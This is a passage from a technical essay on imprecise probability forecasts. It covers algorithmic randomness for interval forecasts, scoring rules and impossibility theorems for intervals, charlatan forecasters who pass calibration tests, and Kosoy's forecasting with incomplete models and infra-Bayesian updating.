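Computability does matter for finding out what the interval is. If a sequence is random for a precise forecast that a program can compute, the smallest interval runs from the lower to the upper limit of the forecasts along the sequence, that is, between the lowest and highest levels to which they keep returning. (For Schnorr randomness, Persiau and colleagues prove this only for forecasts that depend on the date and not on earlier outcomes.)

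Such an interval can be much wider than the frequencies suggest. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2, except on days whose number is a perfect square, when it is 0.8. Squares become rarer, so the overall frequency of rain converges to 0.2. The smallest interval is still 0.2 to 0.8, because a program can recognise squares and bet only on those days. If the exceptions eventually stopped, say after a million days, the smallest interval would be the single value 0.2. A finite record cannot show whether the exceptions ever stop, so it cannot determine which interval is correct.

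Even with an infinite record, the smallest interval that fits a sequence can depend on which bettors are allowed, so I would not read it as a property of the sequence alone. Persiau and colleagues give a sequence whose smallest interval is exactly one half under Schnorr randomness, but contains everything from one half to 1 under computable randomness. The example goes back to a construction by Yongge Wang, in which a program can pick out infinitely many outcomes that are all 1. A bettor who doubles the stake on each of them never loses, but these outcomes come so rarely that the bettor's wealth grows too slowly to count under Schnorr randomness.

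### When no program can be more precise

In all these examples, the interval arises from a changing precise forecast. De Cooman and De Bock prove that this isn't always so if the forecast has to be computable. For every interval, there is a sequence that is random for that interval but not for any computable forecast whose intervals all stay narrower by some fixed margin. Those forecasts include every computable precise forecast, whether constant or changing. The interval itself need not be computable.

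The proof constructs chances that rule out every narrower computable forecast. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, it lists all the computable forecasts that are narrower and assigns the first to every second round, the next to every fourth, the next to every eighth, and so on, so that each is used infinitely often. If the upper bound of the forecast assigned to a round lies clearly below 0.6, the proof sets the chance for that round close to 0.6. Otherwise it sets the chance close to 0.4, which must then lie clearly below the forecast's lower bound, because the forecast's interval is too narrow to reach both ends. A bettor against any one of these forecasts therefore has infinitely many opportunities, each with at least a certain minimum advantage, and gets unboundedly rich. A sequence that is random for the constructed chances is random for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 but for none of the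 narrower forecasts.

Every round in this construction has an exact chance. No program can compute these chances, because they were chosen to make every rival program fail, and a program that computed them would be one of those rivals. So the theorem establishes a limit on what programs can compute about a sequence, and leaves open whether anything in the world lacks an exact chance. De Cooman and De Bock nevertheless conclude that randomness is "inherently imprecise". They mention that several people advised them to claim only that precise forecasts cannot deal adequately with some aspects of randomness. This weaker claim seems closer to what they prove.

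In *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, Persiau, De Bock and De Cooman (2022) drop the requirement that forecasts be computable. They prove that for every interval of positive width, there is a precise forecast that changes over time and has exactly the same random sequences. The result holds for Martin-Löf, computable and Schnorr randomness, but no program can compute such a precise forecast.

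The precise forecast for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is built from an endless list of random zeros and ones. It is 0.4 on days marked 0 and 0.6 on days marked 1. Suppose a program's bets are fair for this forecast but infinitely often unfair for the interval. Then on infinitely many days it places a bet that would be unfair at 0.4, say, and all those days must be marked 1. The program would then have found infinitely many ones on the list without a single zero, which is impossible if the list is random in the required sense. So after some point all the program's bets are fair for the whole interval, and it can get rich against the precise forecast only where it could also get rich against the interval.

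When the interval runs from 0 to 1, the forecast gives rain a probability of either 0 or 1 each day, according to the random list. Every sequence is random for this forecast, even the one that contradicts it every day.

This equivalence holds only for bettors who cannot see the list. In the betting tests described earlier, the forecaster announces each forecast before the bet. If the coin is fair and the forecaster announces 0.4 or 0.6 from a random list, a bettor who hears the announcements typically reaches a wealth of 20 after about 147 tosses. The same bettor makes no profit against an announced interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The same sequences are random for both models, but a practical test can easily distinguish the models.

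### Frequencies that never settle

An older, frequentist approach is to look for imprecision in the data themselves. Peter Walley and the engineer Terrence Fine began this work in the 1980s, and Fine's group continued it. Its central idea is that a frequency which never converges is evidence for a set of probabilities. The lower and upper probabilities are the limits between which the frequency keeps fluctuating.

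A coin's frequency of heads never settles if the chance of heads is 0.4 for a block of tosses, 0.6 for a block ten times as long, 0.4 for one ten times as long again, and so on. The overall frequency keeps swinging between about 0.42 and 0.58. No constant chance can account for this, so a constant forecast has to be an interval. But a finite record can't establish that the swings will continue. Nor does a stable frequency establish a constant chance, since a coin whose chance of heads alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 from toss to toss has a stable frequency of 0.5.

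De Cooman and De Bock argue on topological grounds that the distinction between precise and imprecise forecasts matters less than it seems, and that the important distinction is between the vacuous forecast, which is the interval from 0 to 1, and all others. All sequences are random for the vacuous forecast. For any other constant forecast, whether precise or an interval, the random sequences form a meagre set, which means they are rare in a topological sense. Outside a meagre set, every sequence has a frequency that keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. In terms of probability, however, almost all sequences are random for an interval when the chances lie within it.

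A frequentist also needs to estimate the bounds. Cattaneo (2017), in *Empirical Interpretation of Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that a set of probabilities has a clear empirical meaning only if it can be estimated from finite amounts of data, and finds that this is possible to arbitrary accuracy only in very limited settings. In one of Cattaneo's examples, one marble is drawn from each of a series of bags of black and white marbles, and the proportion of black marbles in each bag lies within a fixed interval. If all the proportions are equal, the common proportion can be estimated from the draws in the long run, as Jacob Bernoulli showed in 1713. If they vary, it may be possible to learn very little about the interval from the draws. For example, if a separate hidden coin toss decides whether each bag is 40 or 60 percent black, the draws are indistinguishable from draws from bags that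 are all half black (as with the hidden choice of coins in the previous section), and no method can recover the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

For a credal world model, this particular case is harmless, because the chance of a black marble given the history is exactly one half.

### The objection from changing chances

A critic can accept all of this and still see no need for sets, because a precise chance that changes over time explains any record equally well. In the example with the blocks, the critic is clearly right. The pattern is simple, and anyone who knows it should forecast 0.4 and 0.6 at the right times instead of the interval.

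The objection is weaker when nobody knows the pattern. Persiau and colleagues take the objection to its extreme by proving that every sequence is random for the precise forecast that gives each actual outcome a probability of 1. Stating this forecast requires knowing the whole sequence. The forecast built from a random list has the same problem, because no finite amount of data would allow anyone to learn the list. An interval is only two numbers, and Persiau and colleagues argue that learning these is a much more realistic aim. They present this as a preliminary case for a statistics based on intervals.

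This is a good practical reason for using intervals, though it doesn't show that exact chances don't exist. Cattaneo's result also suggests that even two numbers can be hard to learn. Data can rule out constant intervals that are too narrow, one pattern at a time. But an interval that passes every such test may still not contain the chance of the next toss.

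## Scoring imprecise forecasts and catching uninformative ones

A forecaster can pass any validity test by giving wide enough intervals, since the vacuous forecast of 0 to 1 always passes. One remedy is to report two numbers, as researchers do with coverage and efficiency for credal classifiers, but someone must then decide how much efficiency to give up for more coverage. A single score that rewarded both truth and narrowness would remove the need for that decision, and such scores exist for precise forecasts.

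### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who gives rain a chance of x pays a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry. If the true chance is r, the average penalty is

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the one before it is smallest when x equals r. So a forecaster who believes the chance is r expects the lowest penalty from announcing r. A score is proper if forecasters never expect to do better by announcing something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they always expect to do worse.

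The Brier score also penalizes uninformative forecasts. When the true chance of rain alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated but receives an average penalty of 0.25 a day, compared with 0.16 for one who announces the true chances.

Squared-error scoring needs a single probability, so it can't be applied directly to an interval. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, avoids this problem by converting imprecise assessments into precise ones before scoring them. This discards the width of each interval. For example, if each interval were replaced by its midpoint, forecasts of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0 to 1 would both be scored as 0.5.

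Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, score an interval using both its lower end, l, and its upper end, u. The penalty is (1 − u)² if it rains and l² if it doesn't. The vacuous forecast, [0, 1], then gets a perfect score of 0, so the score also needs a penalty for width. The table shows the total penalty when the added penalty per unit of width is 0, 0.25 or 1. All four intervals are centred on 0.5, so the total is the same whether or not it rains.

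| Forecast | Width is free | Width costs 0.25 | Width costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.25–0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0–1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

A forecaster who really believes that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.6 should never say so under any of these penalties for width, because another announcement will score better whatever the weather. Changing the penalty only changes which announcement scores better.

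### Why no single number works

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous score that assigns a single number is strictly proper for interval forecasts. A score is continuous if a slight change in the interval changes the penalty only slightly.

Any score gives a forecast two penalties, one for rain and one for dry weather. If both of forecast A's penalties are at least as low as forecast B's, a person who believes B has no reason to announce B instead of A. The theorem follows if every score has such a pair of forecasts.

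To find two different forecasts where one scores at least as well as the other whether or not it rains, start with two that have different penalties for rain, say exactly 0.2 and the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. We can change the first gradually into the second by raising both ends to 0.6 and then the upper end to 0.8, or by raising the upper end to 0.8 and then the lower end to 0.6. Along each route, the penalty for rain passes through every value between its starting and final values. Some forecast on the first route therefore has the same penalty for rain as a different forecast on the second. Whichever of these two has the lower penalty for dry weather is at least as good as the other in both cases. If their dry penalties are also equal, the two forecasts always get the same score. The argument doesn't apply to precise forecasts, because they lie on a line and there is only one route between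 two points on a line.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a similar theorem that doesn't need continuity but uses a stricter definition of a proper score. An honest report must have at least as good an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. A forecaster with no idea about the weather includes distributions that make rain certain or impossible, so the vacuous forecast must get the best available score in every outcome. But a forecaster with a narrower opinion must also expect to score at least as well by reporting it as by reporting the vacuous forecast. Both conditions can hold only if, for each outcome, every forecast that allows it gets the same score, so the score can't reward any of those forecasts over another.

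### Two scores in a fixed order

Seidenfeld and colleagues get around their own theorem by using two penalties and never adding them up. They assume a cautious forecaster, who judges an announcement by its highest expected penalty over the forecaster's credal set. The first penalty depends only on the announced lower end: (1 − l)² if it rains and 1 + l² if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is r, its expected value is

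1 + l² − 2rl,

which is highest when r is as low as the forecaster thinks possible. For someone who believes that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.3, the worst case is 1 + l² − 0.4l, and this is lowest when l is 0.2. The second penalty, 1 + (1 − u)² for rain and u² for dry weather, draws out the upper end of 0.3 in the same way.

Adding the two penalties would let the forecaster hedge, because the first is worst when rain is unlikely and the second when rain is likely. A forecaster with no idea about the weather would be penalized 2 in total for honestly saying 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for saying exactly 0.5, whether or not it rains. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore make the score lexicographic, so the second penalty matters only when forecasts tie on the first. The combined score is strictly proper for cautious forecasters. With several events, each has its own pair of penalties.

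This score does catch uninformative forecasts. The vacuous forecast receives 1 on both penalties every day. If the true chance is always 0.25, the forecast 0.2 to 0.3 averages 0.94 on the first penalty and 0.44 on the second.

The lexicographic score is less good at ranking forecasters who are wrong. In the same climate, the forecast 0.6 to 0.7 receives penalties of 1.06 and 0.64, so it ranks below the vacuous forecast if the first penalty is compared first and above it if the second is. The order of comparison affects this ranking but not the incentive to be honest, so Seidenfeld and colleagues' remark that the order is irrelevant applies only to the incentive. A lexicographic score also can't train a neural network in the usual way, which requires the gradient of a single number.

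### Charging for two kinds of error

That last drawback is one reason Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps a single-number score and gives up strict propriety. Konek starts from the gambles that a forecaster with a given credal set would accept. Accepting a gamble that loses is a type 1 error, and declining one that would have won is a type 2 error. The score adds up both kinds of error over all gambles, giving more weight to larger losses and larger missed gains. The vacuous forecaster accepts only gambles that cannot lose, so they make no type 1 errors but make a type 2 error on every winning gamble that could have lost.

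Rain tickets make this concrete. If tickets at every price from 0 to 1 count equally, and type 1 errors count k times as much as type 2 errors, the penalty is proportional to

(1 − l)² + k(1 − u)² if it rains, and u² + kl² if it stays dry.

With k = 1, anyone with a precise belief does best to announce it. With k = 3, the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 has a loss of 0.75 whatever the outcome, while the vacuous forecast and exactly 0.5 both have a loss of 1. A cautious forecaster who knows nothing and one who is sure that the chance is 0.5 should therefore make the same announcement. Each value of k favours particular interval widths, as we would expect from the theorem.

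Konek's aim is more modest than strict propriety. For every credal set, there should be some score under which no rival beats it in every outcome, while every incoherent pattern of accepting gambles is beaten this way. For three outcomes, Konek constructs a score by a method he calls "lamentably baroque". The construction meets the first requirement for credal sets with some interior, but whether it meets the second depends on two unproved conjectures.

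Konek also argues that dishonest forecasts can be useful. Some forecasters are so afraid of being wrong that their intervals are too wide, and a score that encourages narrower ones may draw out information they would have withheld. Public health officials may instead want a score that encourages wider intervals. Choosing a score this way is sensible when the person choosing it knows which errors are worse. But the announced interval then depends on that person's preferences as well as the forecaster's evidence, which can mislead someone who later treats it as a claim about where the true probability lies.

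The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths in the United States, used a score of this general kind. It gave each interval a penalty equal to its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome missed it. The Hub then combined the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. These forecasts are intervals for quantities, although Konek treats them as imprecise forecasts, and the formula doesn't transfer to intervals for probabilities. With α = 0.1 and a true chance of rain of 0.25, the correct forecast of 0.2 to 0.3 would get an average penalty of 6.6, while the vacuous forecast of 0 to 1 would get a penalty of only 1.

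### Scoring the decision instead of the forecast

Fröhlich and Williamson doubt that anyone can score an imprecise forecast in isolation. Their score depends on a decision problem and a model of the data. An agent uses the forecast to pick the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and the score is the loss that results. The data come from several distributions, such as one for each country, and the forecaster's overall score is the highest average loss under any one of them.

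Under this score, no fixed forecast does better than the set of distributions that the data come from. Other forecasts may do equally well, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, if the only decision is whether to carry an umbrella, all forecasts that would lead someone to carry it get the same score.

Using more decision problems distinguishes more forecasts. If a rival set has a different closed convex hull from the true set, the two sets give different upper expectations for some loss. Suppose the true set gives 3 and the rival gives 5. When offered a choice between this loss and a certain loss of 4, an agent using the true set chooses the uncertain loss, and an agent using the rival chooses the certain one. The true set does better on this decision because its choice has a worst-case expected loss of 3 instead of 4. A similar choice works if the true set gives the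 higher upper expectation. But no single decision problem distinguishes the true set from all such rivals.

For one known decision problem, a precise forecast is often good enough. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the best forecast is the distribution in the convex hull that makes the decision hardest, if that distribution leaves no ties between actions. Ties matter when the best action is a compromise. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. One action loses 2 under the first outcome and 7 under the second, another loses 6 and 3, and a third loses 4 and 5. If either outcome might be certain, the third action has the smallest worst-case loss. No precise forecast makes it the only best choice, because its losses are the averages of the other two actions' losses.

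Their umbrella example, in which the same forecaster serves two countries, shows that good decisions and calibration do not always go together. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting wet has a loss of 0.9, so an umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 0.1.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cloudy days | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Chance of rain when cloudy | 0.95 | 0.85 |
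| Chance of rain when sunny | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A forecaster who passes on the full range announces a chance of rain of 0.85 to 0.95 for cloudy days and 0.05 to 0.15 for sunny ones. The cautious agent then carries an umbrella even on sunny days, because the average loss could reach 0.135 without one but is at most 0.095 with one. The agent's average loss is 0.059 in country A and 0.022 in country B. A forecaster who announces country A's exact chances everywhere does better, because the agent then carries an umbrella only on cloudy days and loses an average of 0.029 in A and 0.027 in B. The intervals lead to excessive caution because they don't reflect how rare sunny days are in country B, where rain on such days is more likely.

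Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by imagining that the forecaster insures the agent's losses, at a price equal to the highest expected loss under the forecast. The forecast is calibrated if this price exactly covers the average loss under the worst of the data distributions. The precise forecaster is badly calibrated in country B, where it charges 0.009 a day on average and pays out 0.027. The interval forecaster charges 0.015 on cloudy days and 0.095 on sunny ones, which exactly match the worst average loss on each kind of day. When the data model is precise, the best forecast is also calibrated, but here the agent must choose between better decisions and trustworthy prices.

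The vacuous forecaster also fails exact calibration, because it would charge 0.1 every day, far more than the agent ever loses on average when it is cloudy. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the only set calibrated for every decision problem, up to its convex hull, is the set of true distributions given what the forecaster can see. A forecaster using a narrower set would charge too little in some problem, and one using a wider set would charge too much in some problem, though never too little.

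One experiment used US survey data to predict whether people had a job, treating each state as a separate distribution. The imprecise forecast was the set of predictions from 50 simple models, one for each state. On test data, it had the worst score of seven forecasts in three of four decision problems. In one of them, its worst-case loss was 0.127, compared with 0.105 for a precise model trained for that problem. But the losses it predicted were almost always high enough, while those predicted by the precise forecasts were sometimes far too low.

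The main limitation is that, in this framework, the set describes variety in the data rather than the forecaster's ignorance. If all the data come from one unknown distribution, the best forecast is that distribution, and a forecaster who doesn't know it gets no credit for admitting so. Fröhlich and Williamson suspect that earlier researchers arrived at impossibility theorems because they tried to reward this admission. A credal world model usually expresses ignorance of a single true distribution after each history, so Fröhlich and Williamson's score only partly suits it.

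### Hiding how the forecast will be used

Singh and colleagues try to reward forecasters for honestly reporting their ignorance. In their scheme, the forecaster receives a share of the gains made by the person who uses the forecast, say a farmer. Before the forecast, the farmer tells the forecaster the odds of using each possible rule for turning a set of probabilities into a decision. The farmer draws one of these rules after receiving the forecast. For an interval, this can mean picking a random point between its ends and acting as if that were the chance of rain. A fixed rule would not be enough, because if the farmer always acted on the midpoint, the forecaster could announce the midpoint alone and get the same result.

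The scheme is strictly proper if every rule has some chance of being drawn and the forecaster resolves their own indecision by the same rule as the farmer. For example, when the farmer uses the point a third of the way up the announced interval, the forecaster must judge the result as if the true chance lay a third of the way up the interval they believe in. Only an honest announcement makes the two points agree for every draw. The farmer's decision problem must also have a different best action for each distribution, which rules out a choice between carrying an umbrella and leaving it at home.

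Honesty here depends mostly on the assumption about the forecaster. Suppose the farmer draws a point uniformly from the announced range and scores it with the Brier score. A forecaster who has no idea about the weather and follows the rule expects a penalty of about 0.17 from announcing 0 to 1. But the penalty averaged over the draws will be 0.33 whether or not it rains, which is worse than the 0.25 from announcing exactly 0.5. The forecaster stays honest only by treating the chance of rain as if it depended on the farmer's draw. The earlier impossibility theorem still applies to any forecaster who doesn't.

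A score that gives forecasters an incentive to be honest can still favor an invalid forecast over a valid one. If the true chance is r, an interval with midpoint m and width w receives an average penalty of (m − r)² + w²/12 + r(1 − r). When the chance alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the valid forecast of 0.2 to 0.8 receives an average penalty of 0.28, while the invalid forecast of exactly 0.5 receives only 0.25.

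### Passing a test without knowing anything

Forecasters may also have no honest opinion to report. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) recount in *On comparison of expert*. The forecaster does this by choosing the forecasts partly at random.

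The trick requires randomness, because otherwise it could rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, making every forecast badly wrong. A random forecast protects against this as long as the weather can't depend on the latest draw. Suppose the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. So far, it has rained on more than 40 percent of the days given 0.4 and on fewer than 50 percent of the days given 0.5. The forecaster picks between these two values at random. If it rains, the record for 0.4 gets worse if 0.4 was drawn, and the record for 0.5 improves if 0.5 was drawn. A dry day does the opposite. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel, and what remains depends only on the gap between the two values. If no value has a good record, there is always a neighbouring pair like this, because rain can only be too frequent for a forecast of 0 and too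 rare for a forecast of 1. Using more closely spaced values makes the remaining error as small as desired.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky report that Ehud Lehrer, and Alvaro Sandroni with Smorodinsky and Vohra, extended this result to wider families of calibration tests. Sandroni then proved that no test can reliably pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and also fail every charlatan who randomises.

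The reasoning is simplest for a test that lasts a fixed number of days and passes the true probabilities at least 95 percent of the time. The test can be treated as a game in which Nature chooses the weather and the charlatan chooses a complete forecasting method. If the charlatan knew the odds with which Nature picks each sequence, they could forecast with those odds and pass at least 95 percent of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a player who has a good reply to every random strategy of the opponent also has one random strategy that is almost as good against all of them. So the charlatan can pass about 95 percent of the time whatever the weather. The same argument applies to betting tests if the bettor fixes their betting method in advance and the charlatan knows it.

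These theorems concern precise forecasts, but their conclusions also hold for intervals. A precise forecast is an interval of zero width, so a randomising forecaster can pass the interval versions of the same tests, and announcing a narrow interval around each value covers the remaining calibration error. Limiting the width of the intervals rules out vacuous forecasts, but a charlatan who randomises can still pass. The game argument needs only one acceptable forecast for each way Nature might choose the weather, and the true probabilities are always narrow enough to meet the limit.

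Intervals make it possible to pass without randomizing, but only the vacuous forecast, [0, 1], can do this on every sequence. If a forecaster uses a fixed rule to choose from a finite list of other intervals, the weather can be wet whenever the upper end is below 1 and dry otherwise, which puts the frequencies outside the intervals.

Some authors reduce this problem by restricting the processes that a true expert might be describing, while Lance Fortnow and Vohra limit the charlatan's computing power. A credal world model that is fixed before testing and makes no random choices is much less of a concern, because it cannot adapt to the test in this way. The theorems are more relevant to systems that keep adjusting their forecasts in response to their own record.

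### Comparing forecasters with each other

Another defence is to test several forecasters at once. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which groups days by the combination of forecasts the experts made. Suppose the chance of rain alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, one expert announces these chances, and a charlatan always says 0.5. The charlatan is calibrated when tested alone, but cross-calibration separates the 0.2 days from the 0.8 days, and 0.5 is wrong in both groups. Kavaler and Smorodinsky report that a true expert passes this test whatever strategies the others use. If a true expert takes part, a charlatan can have a positive probability of passing only for a topologically small set of processes.

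To compare two experts who make precise forecasts, Kavaler and Smorodinsky divide the probability that one gave to the whole record by the probability that the other gave it. This ratio is the first expert's wealth from betting against the second. In the example, the expert's wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 days.

They require a comparison to treat both experts alike, never rank an ignorant expert above one who knows the true probabilities, and have some chance of favouring an expert when something happens that only the other had ruled out. They prove that essentially only one test meets all three conditions, and it depends on how the ratio behaves over an infinite record. The test may declare no winner. It is certain to identify the expert who knows the true probabilities only if one expert considers some set of sequences certain and the other considers it impossible.

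A valid interval forecaster passes a cross-calibration test in the long run, as it would pass a calibration test on any other groups chosen before the outcomes. When the expert from the example is also forecasting, the constant forecast 0.4 to 0.6 fails and 0.2 to 0.8 passes. But the vacuous forecast, 0 to 1, also passes, so the result that charlatans rarely pass holds only for precise forecasts.

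The uniqueness theorem of Kavaler and Smorodinsky is also proved only for precise forecasts, and it is hard to see how to extend it, because an interval forecaster gives the record a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose one forecaster's intervals always lie inside another's. Whatever the outcomes, the wider forecaster does at least as well when we compare the highest probabilities the two allow for the record, and the narrower one does at least as well when we compare the lowest.

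## Forecasters that learn from sets of models

In a betting test, bettors look for profitable bets against given forecasts. A forecaster who knows how the bettors will bet can choose forecasts that leave them nothing to gain. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses this idea to build a forecaster that learns from a list of partial descriptions of the world, several of which may be true at once.

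### Models of part of the world

An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Kosoy's main example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before. The model contains every distribution under which the copying is certain, and it does not constrain the first bit of each pair. Those bits could come from a fair coin, a complicated program or an opponent who reads the forecasts before choosing.

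This particular model is also a credal world model without actions, because its set for the next bit contains every distribution at the start of each pair and a single distribution after the pair's first bit. Incomplete models are more general because they needn't be rectangular. For example, an incomplete model could contain only the distributions for a coin with a fixed, unknown bias and their mixtures.

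A model can also restrict each observation slightly. In another of Kosoy's examples, a sensor has three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 0.1. This model describes any process seen through a sensor that replaces the real reading with a random one 30 percent of the time.

### Prices that leave no profit

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next bit is 1, and the forecast is the ticket's price, p. The first bit of the pair was 1, so under the copying model the ticket is certain to pay. A gambler who backs that model buys 1 − p tickets. A second gambler backs a model in which no bit has more than a 0.7 chance of being 1, and sells p − 0.7 tickets when p is above 0.7. At a price of 0.85, the first gambler buys as many tickets as the second sells, so the forecast is 0.85.

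If the copying model is true, the first gambler gains 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and the second loses the same amount. If the second gambler has a budget of 1, they run out of money after about 45 such rounds. The price then goes to 1, because the first gambler would keep buying at any lower price.

A suitable price always exists if the gamblers' bets change continuously with the price. If they want to buy at a price of 1, the forecaster charges 1, and no ticket they buy can make a profit. If they want to sell at 0, the forecaster sets the price at 0. Otherwise their net demand is zero at some price in between. Continuity also means that this forecaster, unlike the charlatans of the previous section, doesn't need to randomise. If a gambler switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, there might be no price at which net demand is zero.

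Kosoy's forecaster has to price every gamble on the infinite future at once. Write β(μ, x) for what the gamblers' combined bet returns on the sequence x when the forecast is μ. They pay its expected value under μ, so their profit is

β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)].

A fixed-point theorem guarantees a forecast μ that puts all its probability on the sequences where β(μ, ·) is highest. The gamblers then pay as much for their combined bet as it could possibly return, so their combined profit is never positive.

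One gambler could still win without limit while the others lose, so Kosoy limits their losses. Each gambler plays with every whole-number budget b at once, with weight 1/b³, and can therefore lose at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. The kth gambler on the list also gets a weight of 1/k², which limits the gamblers' total losses to about 2.71. Since the gamblers never make a combined profit, no gambler's weighted gains can exceed this total.

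The method is a version of logical induction, in which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had earlier used a simpler version, called defensive forecasting, for single yes-or-no events.

### Gamblers who back a model

In the tests described earlier, the bettor looks for bets that are fair under every distribution in a set, but a gambler who backs a model M needs bets that are profitable at the market's prices under every distribution in M. If M is convex, such bets exist whenever the forecast is outside M, because some gamble then has a higher expected value under every member of M than under the forecast.

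Each model has one gambler for each tolerance ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the forecast's distance r from the model is at most ε, the gambler does nothing. Otherwise the gambler places a bet of size at most r − ε whose expected profit, if the model is true, is at least ½(r − ε)r. The expected profit is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the bet. Some bets take a long time to settle, so the gambler places no new ones while the gap between the best and worst possible results of the open bets is greater than 1.

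If the model is true, such a gambler has probability zero of falling infinitely far into debt, and would become infinitely rich if its bets added up to an unlimited amount. The prices rule out infinite riches, so its total bets must be finite. This requires the forecast's distance from the model to eventually stay below any level greater than ε. Because there is a gambler for every tolerance ε, the distance must shrink to zero.

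### The convergence theorem

Let H be a countable list of incomplete models, and suppose for simplicity that each observation has finitely many possible values. Write F_n(x) for the forecast after the first n observations of the sequence x. Write M_n(x) for the model M conditioned on those observations, meaning the closure of the set of conditional distributions of all members that gave them positive probability. Kosoy proves that there is a forecaster F such that, for every model M in H and every true distribution μ in M,

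d_n(F_n(x), M_n(x)) → 0 as n → ∞, with μ-probability 1.

The distance d_n is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric,

d_n(μ, ν) = the supremum of E_μ[f] − E_ν[f] over all gambles f with max |f| + Lip_n(f) ≤ 1,

where Lip_n(f) measures how steeply f changes between similar sequences. The distance from a forecast to a set is the smallest distance to any of its members. (The theorem also covers continuous observations, under conditions on how one conditions the model.)

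The metric for comparing forecasts has to change at each step, because all forecasts must agree with the past and would therefore converge under a fixed metric even if they disagreed completely about the next observation. In the bit example, Kosoy therefore gives two continuations a distance of 1 if they differ at the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ one bit later, and so on. If the next bit is due to be a copy and the forecast is within 0.01 of the copying model, the forecast gives that copy a probability of at least 0.985. The guarantee falls to 0.835 for the copy four bits later, and there is none for the copy eight bits later. However, the probability of a copy at any fixed number of pairs ahead converges to 1.

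The theorem is weaker than the corresponding result for Bayesian forecasters, which gives convergence in total variation and so covers events in the infinite future. Kosoy's forecaster could satisfy the theorem and still be certain that the copying will fail some day, as long as it considers a failure at any particular step less and less likely.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the forecaster learns anything within a model. Suppose a model consists of a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads, a coin with a 0.7 chance, and all mixtures of the two. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the conditioned model still contains both coins, because each distribution is conditioned separately, regardless of how well it predicted those tosses. The theorem then guarantees only that the forecast will be between about 0.3 and 0.7. The forecast is guaranteed to converge to 0.3 only if the list also contains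 the first coin as a separate model.

Kosoy gives no rate of convergence and does not analyse how much computation the forecasts require. The proof shows that suitable prices exist but does not give a practical way to find them. The theorem also covers only prediction and guarantees nothing about an agent's actions.

### When every complete hypothesis is false

A Bayesian forecaster normally needs the true distribution among its hypotheses to predict well. Suppose the first bits of the pairs alternate between 0 and 1, and the second bits copy them. A Bayesian starts with two equally probable hypotheses. Under one, the first bits are fair coin tosses and the second bits copy them. Under the other, the first bits alternate and the second bits are fair coin tosses. Each hypothesis is right about one bit in each pair and gives every pair that occurs a probability of 1/2, so the two are equally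 probable again after each complete pair. In the middle of each pair, the Bayesian gives the copy a probability of only 2/3, however long the pattern has lasted.

Kosoy's forecaster can have the copying and the alternation as two incomplete models. Both are true, so the forecast converges to both, and the probability of the right next bit goes to 1. The Bayesian could fix the problem by adding a hypothesis that combines the two patterns. With ten separate patterns, though, there are 1,024 combinations, and the parts that nobody understands still need some made-up probabilities. (For predicting only the next bit, Kosoy notes that the copying example is a case of an older method called sleeping experts, in which each expert predicts only on some rounds.)

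In some settings, adding hypotheses doesn't help. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may fall outside it, which makes the opponent's assumption false. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

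### Updating when there are actions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, extends the approach to agents that act. Each hypothesis gives every policy (a rule for choosing actions) a credal set over possible histories. An agent may have a prior over several hypotheses, but it assigns no probabilities to the members of each set. The agent ranks policies by their lower expectation.

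Conditioning every member of the set separately can make such an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a robot's credal set consists of two distributions, A and B, and their mixtures. A signal is red or green with equal probability under both. If the signal is green, the robot earns 1 under A and 0 under B, whatever it does. If the signal is red, the robot goes left or right and earns the following amounts:

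| Action after red | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.9 |

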